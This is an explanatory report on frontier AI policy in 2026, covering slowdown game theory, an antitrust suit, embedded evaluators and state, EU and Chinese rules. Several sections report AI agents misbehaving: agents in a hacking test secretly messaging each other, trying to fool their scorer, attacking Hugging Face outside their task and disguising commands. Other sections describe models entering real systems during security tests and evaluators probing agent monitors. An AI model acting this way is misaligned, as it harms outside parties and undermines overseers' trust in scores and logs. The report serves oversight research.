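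| 3 | 14 / 24 | 4 / 39 | −10 / 0 |
| 2 | 6 / 16 | −9 / 26 | −10 / 0 |
| 1 | −2 / 8 | −22 / 13 | −10 / 0 |
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |

Case A is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the slowdown. A developer loses 10 by slowing and gets back only 8 from its own restraint, so it always does better by staying out. If all five stay out, each gets 0 instead of 30. Slowing is still worthwhile here with one holdout, because the other four do better than if nobody slowed. The same would be true if only two developers slowed.

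Lost customers make the claim more plausible. With one holdout, the remaining four get 17 each, which is still better than if nobody slowed. The holdout would have to take more than 22 from each of them to make slowing worse for them. But any of the four could now get 39 by leaving. If one does, the other three get 4 each, and if another follows, the last two lose 9 each. The slowdown is still worthwhile after the first holdout, but that holdout starts a series of departures that could make it worthless.

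A holdout does the most damage in Case B, but a developer that expects the others to slow has no selfish reason to hold out, since it gets 30 by joining and 0 by refusing. Slowing is in a developer's interest only if the chance that all four others will slow is above one in four, because a quarter of the 40 benefit just offsets the 10 it loses by slowing. If the four decide independently, each has to be at least 71% likely to slow.

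Zuckerberg probably rejects these payoffs. He expects "a very positive future for everyone", so he presumably thinks Meta would lose more than it gained by slowing down. In that case, assurances from the other companies would not persuade him. Persuading him would take new evidence about the danger or a penalty for staying out.

### The facts that decide the case

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a reckless team matters because it might win or because the others cut corners to stay ahead of it, so it matters how far behind the holdout is. If Meta were a year behind, its rivals could slow by six months and still be ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap leaves room for a slowdown of weeks, but not of the year or two he hopes for. A holdout that relies on distilling the leaders' models or copying their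 published methods will also slow when they do.

How much a partial slowdown achieves also depends on the source of the danger. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and slowing halves that chance. The total risk is 9.6% if nobody slows, 4.9% if all five do and 5.9% if one stays out, so four developers achieve about four-fifths of the possible reduction, much as in case A. They achieve only about two-fifths if the holdout is more careless than the rest, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that slowing would cut to 5%. And if catastrophe follows as soon as anyone builds an AI beyond a certain capability, four developers achieve nothing lasting by stopping short of it, as in case B.

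The purpose of the delay also matters, because a slowdown without Meta would serve Amodei's purpose better than Altman's. Amodei wants time for alignment research, and a holdout can use the results if the other developers publish them. Altman wanted time for society to prepare for new capabilities, and that time ends when the first developer releases them.

### The antitrust lawsuit

US law made even a partial slowdown risky for the companies that favoured it. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California (Buist v. Anthropic, described in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies breached section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. They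 want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to private companies agreeing on the pace among themselves, but not to a company slowing by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

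The evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his statement that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. After the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs most because it describes the companies working together, whereas approving of an essay is weak evidence of a bargain. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed on speed and did not just discuss safety. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

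Neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant, and Constantin notes that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing closely match the plaintiffs' argument. The lawsuit has therefore made joining a slowdown legally riskier without adding any risk for Meta, the main holdout. In the example, a legal risk worth 5 to each participant would cut the return for each of the four developers from 22 to 17, even if Meta took no customers.

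Safety may not be a good enough defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks this decision arguably stops agencies from excusing a loss of competition on safety grounds.

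### Making an agreement lawful

The quickest remedy is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue similar advisory opinions. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but valued this kind of guidance, partly because an agency can amend it as the technology changes. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. However, a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so while it might have helped the companies in court, it would not have prevented consumers from suing.

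Congress could prevent such suits with a statutory exemption, but that would be politically difficult. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and freedom to agree on limits. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

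These suspicions have some basis. One of the Chamber's experts cites a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A broad exemption would therefore be hard to defend, since it could protect talks about prices or customers as well as risk. The narrow waiver that Amodei originally suggested would be safer, especially if officials attended the meetings and published any resulting limit.

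The government could also set the limit itself. Companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other, and a statute would bind Meta too, so this is the only remedy that deals with both the holdout and the lawsuit. The limit has to be legally binding. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it, so informal approval from the White House would offer little protection. The obstacle is again political, as Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

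### Pledges and agreements that allow for a holdout

Until there is a law, developers that want to slow can limit how much a holdout harms them. One way is a conditional pledge, a promise to slow only if enough others do. In case B, a developer that makes this pledge no longer risks ending up at minus 10, because it does nothing until everyone has joined. Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges of this kind earlier in 2026, but a condition as strict as theirs, which includes Chinese companies, commits them to little because it may never be met.

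Conditional pledges also carry legal risk. "We will slow if you do" looks very much like an offer, and a rival's matching pledge like an acceptance. The plaintiffs in Buist interpret the September statements this way. A developer could reduce this risk by addressing its pledge to a government, for example by promising to support a statutory limit and to comply early once a bill has passed.

A minimum participation clause ends the agreement if membership falls below a set number. If four developers have agreed to slow while a fifth takes customers from them, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 17 to 39 when there is no such clause. With a minimum of four, its departure ends the agreement and its payoff falls to 0, so all four have a reason to stay. The threat to end the agreement is only partly believable, because the remaining three would still gain 4 each by continuing it. The threat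 is more believable with a minimum of three, since the last two would lose 9 each by continuing, but then one of the four can leave without ending the agreement.

Requiring all five companies to take part would remove the chance to free-ride, but it would also let any one of them block the agreement. That is the only sensible rule in case B, but it would be a serious mistake in case A because it gives up a worthwhile slowdown by four.

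The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how such a clause can let an agreement take effect without a major holdout. The protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, but only after Russia ratified it, which gave Russia a lot of bargaining power until then. An AI agreement could similarly set thresholds for both the number of signatories and their combined computing power, because several small developers would not make up for the absence of Meta.

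Exit clauses make joining less risky by letting members leave if a holdout gets too far ahead, but they are easy to write badly. For example, if four companies agree to slow only until a holdout catches up, the holdout can end the slowdown by working faster. A better clause would let members match the holdout's demonstrated capability without going past it, and would require notice. Canada had to give a year's notice when it left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. A year is far too long in AI, but even 30 days would give the other members time to negotiate and a government time to put pressure on the holdout.

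### Anthropic's limit on self-improvement

A developer can also slow down alone if the slowdown is small enough that its rivals don't need to follow. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work immediately. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along.

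A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself even if the research becomes almost instant. If each model has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a legal requirement would allow four to six. Today's models take much longer than two weeks to train, so the 14-day rule is not yet the main limit on the pace of improvement.

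The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back little for now, because the company can continue its research with older models. If a new model makes research 20% faster, the wait sets the company back by 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or a little over two days. If it made research ten times faster, the setback would be almost 13 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is a large advance on the last, which is when researchers most need time to study it. The six-week training delay is a bigger sacrifice, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial".

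The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is some of the best evidence against Zuckerberg's claim that each company can pace itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on developers to keep up in the race. Amodei says the wait may get longer, and Parekh notes that he calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. At 20% faster research, even a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back by only about 15 days per model, but Anthropic has not adopted a wait that long on its own.

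Anthropic's limit avoids the antitrust problem, since the Buist plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work. A rival could adopt the same rule without negotiation. On the day of the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. A rival considering whether to copy the 14-day wait would want to know whether Anthropic was keeping to it. Outsiders cannot see which model Anthropic's researchers used on a particular day, so someone with access to the company's internal records would have to check.

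## Checking a developer from the inside

Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records, so they could find out whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait. Amodei wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave.

### What testing before release misses

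Until recently, outsiders mostly assessed a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It used the model through an API, the connection that customers' programs use, and Anthropic supplied a little extra information. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but its tests alone could not rule that out.

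Harder tasks would help, but an assessor who first sees a model just before its release would still be too late to catch incidents during internal testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model.

Insiders can also test the developer's safeguards. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, describes two such tests. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities, which testing through an API would not have revealed.

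### Anthropic's evaluators since September

Anthropic first hired a consultancy, Accenture. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's September essay, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning how far the models pursue the aims their developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In the announcement, Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

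METR's team started in October. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and access to internal tools roughly as wide as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto METR's findings. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

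That exception mattered on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't see it to check METR's reading.

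Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be very useful to an outside project. A government agency with secure premises could read the full version to provide a second check on METR's judgement without helping competitors.

The access did produce a disagreement. On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that simply endorsed its host would not have published that finding. But the public learned of it 113 days after 15 July, which is a long delay when the concern is that AI research is accelerating.

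### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three reviewers from METR, took on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Under the older terms, the company could have vetoed the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

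The reviewers asked whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. Anthropic had previously called it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. For a 2025 review, METR had also received written answers from the company and interviewed key employees.

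Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

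A customer or minister who read only the word "low" would have missed the reason for the verdict, which is more important than the verdict itself. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards may be safe too, but if it is safe because it is weak, that reassurance will not last as models improve. Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

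### What other developers have accepted

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the promise. Each assessor gets the internal resources that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular evaluation, so the company largely decides in advance what they may examine.

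METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers.

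Apollo's terms for publication are more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. So if an employee warns Apollo about a manager, the public might learn little more than that OpenAI would not confirm a point.

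Less ambitious arrangements have included more developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Meta's participation is encouraging because Meta later refused to coordinate a slowdown, which suggests that a developer may accept inspection even when it rejects limits. METR also lists Amazon among its past partners, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

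The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for companies to hire external safety auditors, as they promised in the September Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so the deadline puts more pressure on the other signatories. A company can meet it by signing a contract, even if the auditor may see very little. Audits can also be narrow in scope. Illinois, the first US state to require third-party audits of frontier developers, asks auditors to verify that a developer follows its own published framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditors need not judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

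### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of what investigators can find out afterwards. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and files, more than 70,000 in all. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the automated scorer. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, although their reasoning shows they recognised that this was outside their task.

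The investigation also changed the explanation for the break-in. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. A developer that believed the earlier account might just have hidden the solutions better, which would not have addressed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

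OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators therefore could not assess whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. But OpenAI widened their access when they asked. They had planned a two-day visit, but after complaining that their data was incomplete, they returned twice to work with a fuller set.

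Even with full access, the evaluators could not have read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The records were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it was running, though all the disguises they saw were small in scale. Evaluators who depend on transcripts still need to know that the models cannot edit those transcripts.

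In their private report to OpenAI, the investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some others. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

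In a comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader blames OpenAI for these restrictions and calls for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The board doesn't need an airline's invitation and can compel it to produce records, so its investigators have less reason to worry about whether they will be invited back.

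### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Donations pay for its staff, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It could therefore lose one developer's cooperation without going bankrupt, whereas an auditor that depends on fees has to please its clients.

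Donors can also create a conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Bak-Coleman argues that many of them depend on charities whose wealthy donors also invest in AI companies, and that staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He applies METR's own test, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests that few people would trust an assessment of an oil company by a group that the company's investors fund.

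*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) also raises concerns about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would exclude many of the METR staff with such ties.

None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and its two November documents are hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects Anthropic. But few people outside this small community know how to assess a frontier model, so strict rules on personal ties would exclude many of the most competent evaluators now. Such rules could become practical as governments and universities train more evaluators. Rotating evaluators is a less demanding precaution. The forum's letter uses the US nuclear regulator's resident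 inspectors as a model, and the regulator moves them to a different plant after seven years at most.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Bank regulation offers a version of such funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, charges them a compulsory levy. A bank that dislikes a finding cannot withhold the levy, but it can change regulators by switching to a state charter. A similar scheme for AI would therefore work better if developers could not choose their supervisor.

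### What happens when an evaluator objects

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Both see a firm's daily work and can ask questions before a problem becomes public, but their powers are almost opposite.

| | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR testing Mythos 5 before release | The model through an API, plus a little company information | A summary | Publish it |
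| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, about as widely as Anthropic's risk team | Findings, after redactions | Publish, or persuade managers |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions | Publish, or persuade managers |
| US bank supervisors | Any of the bank's books and records, by law | Very little about individual banks | Order changes, fine the bank or restrict its business |

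A bank supervisor can force a bank to act, but keeps most findings secret so as not to start a run on it. An evaluator such as METR cannot make Anthropic act, but if the company ignored a warning, METR could publish it and hope that customers, investors or a government reacted. Publication is too slow to stop a training run that is already going wrong. An agreement could instead oblige the company to pause training while its board considered an evaluator's written objection, though the outcome would still depend on the board.

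Regulators with legal powers do not always use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An evaluator with the power to halt a training run could also hesitate, particularly if a halt would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

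### Late discovery and the evaluators' own accidents

A developer can disclose only the incidents it has noticed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

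METR's request for the transcripts helped to expose the fourth case before METR had analysed anything. But METR's six people would need nearly 13 working years to read those 9.2 million transcripts, even if each person read one a minute. Random samples help find common problems, but an evaluator would need about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in 100,000 runs. If the company picks the sample, or leaves out a batch by accident as Anthropic did, even a very large sample may contain no examples of the problem.

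In August Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk upward.

Evaluators can cause accidents too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. It believes it lost no sensitive information, but every evaluator with deep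 access is another target for anyone seeking a developer's secrets.

### When a developer admits nobody

Most outside projects have no embedded evaluators, so a government must rely on people who already know something about them, and incident reports are one source. METR has proposed that developers log every case in which an agent clearly violates people's intentions, and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. A careless developer may not keep such a log, but the victims of an attack can report it without the developer's consent.

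Reporting schemes miss a lot if they only cover incidents that cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only the property clause could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack. Yet researchers learned more from that attack about how groups of agents misbehave than they would have from many accidents that did more harm. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from US pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI could reward companies for looking for incidents.

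Whistleblowers can reveal problems that victims don't see, such as a warning that managers dismissed or a test they cut short. They are especially useful at a developer like xAI, which is subject to US law but has published little about its safety work. An employee needs somewhere confidential to report, an official who understands the evidence, and protection against dismissal and lawsuits. Fear of losing money can also keep people silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company released former staff from the agreements only after journalists published the terms.

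A tip is usually incomplete and sometimes mistaken or malicious, so somebody has to check it against records that the developer may refuse to hand over. Employees of a state laboratory or a secret programme also risk prison, and a foreign government can do little to protect them unless they can leave the country.

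## Turning voluntary practice into legal duties

A developer can refuse outside evaluators as long as their access depends on its consent. A law removes the need for consent and can cover every developer above a given size. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Senator Adam Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that legislation was necessary to make all companies accept them.

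A law also helps developers that are already careful. They lose less by paying for tests if their rivals have to pay too, and they can't drop the tests when competition gets tougher, the way four companies dropped their pause pledges. How much a law changes an unwilling developer's behaviour depends on the penalty and on whether any official can stop a model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a risk report with each new frontier model. SB 53 is also one of the few laws that cover unreleased models, since it requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries,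 normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody is hurt or killed. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception clause could have covered it, and whether it did is arguable. A federal draft from June 2026 would not have required actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deception.

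California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than three minutes of its revenue. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it more.

SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A framework that lists procedures the company "may utilize", as xAI's does, is hard to break. Firmer wording can still be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply. No penalty appears to have followed. Outsiders can't yet judge how well developers report incidents, because the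 reports are confidential and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The main differences from California's law are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has since passed its own law, which requires audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them sets up a system for approving models before release.

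### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also demand access to the model and test it.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer whose model will pass 10^25 training operations must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning this. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta that would be around $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how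 strictly it will do so. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Developers must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code also sets deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

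The Act has a large gap, though, because it exempts military uses and most research and development before a model goes on the market. A company that sold nothing and used its best model only to build a better one could argue that the Act did not apply.

### China's rules for its own developers

Chinese developers already need something close to permission before they open a chatbot to the public. Interim measures in force since 15 August 2023 require a service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests, in which the assessor puts at least 1,000 questions to the model and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Officials can order corrections or suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, developers have also had to label AI-generated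 content.

These rules mainly cover content. The standard deals with politically forbidden material, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. It includes a request that developers pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but no test for either. The measures also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very capable system and use it internally without filing anything. However, China already has officials who can refuse a release, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new agency.

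| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Much the same | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Generative AI services open to the public in China |
| Main duties | Framework, risk reports, incident reports in 15 days | Much the same, but incident reports in 72 hours | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Security assessment, filing, content controls |
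| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | August 2023 |
| Can an official stop a model? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Approval before release in the United States

The federal government has no licensing law for AI models, but since June 2026 it has acted as if it did. President Trump's order of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). That month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their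 safeguards.

In August the White House finalised a nominally voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer may therefore need to meet a standard it has not read. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

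The legal basis is also doubtful. LawAI objects that officials are using powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which supports a bill requiring a shutdown mechanism, complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". These doubts matter most when a developer is unwilling to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated, but a company that went to court might well win.

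Another worry is political control. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. If the same people set secret standards, control the testers and decide on releases, they could withdraw approval from a developer for criticising the president, or grant it too easily to one they favour.

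### Three bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious bills that would write this practice into law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then released a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

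| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for release | No, but models must meet government standards | Yes | No |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block a model | Yes, including emergency orders | Yes | Yes |
| Power to make a developer change course | Can limit growth in capabilities and require human oversight | Can withhold approval | No binding federal safety standards |
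| Stricter state law | Stays in force | Stays in force | Stays in force |

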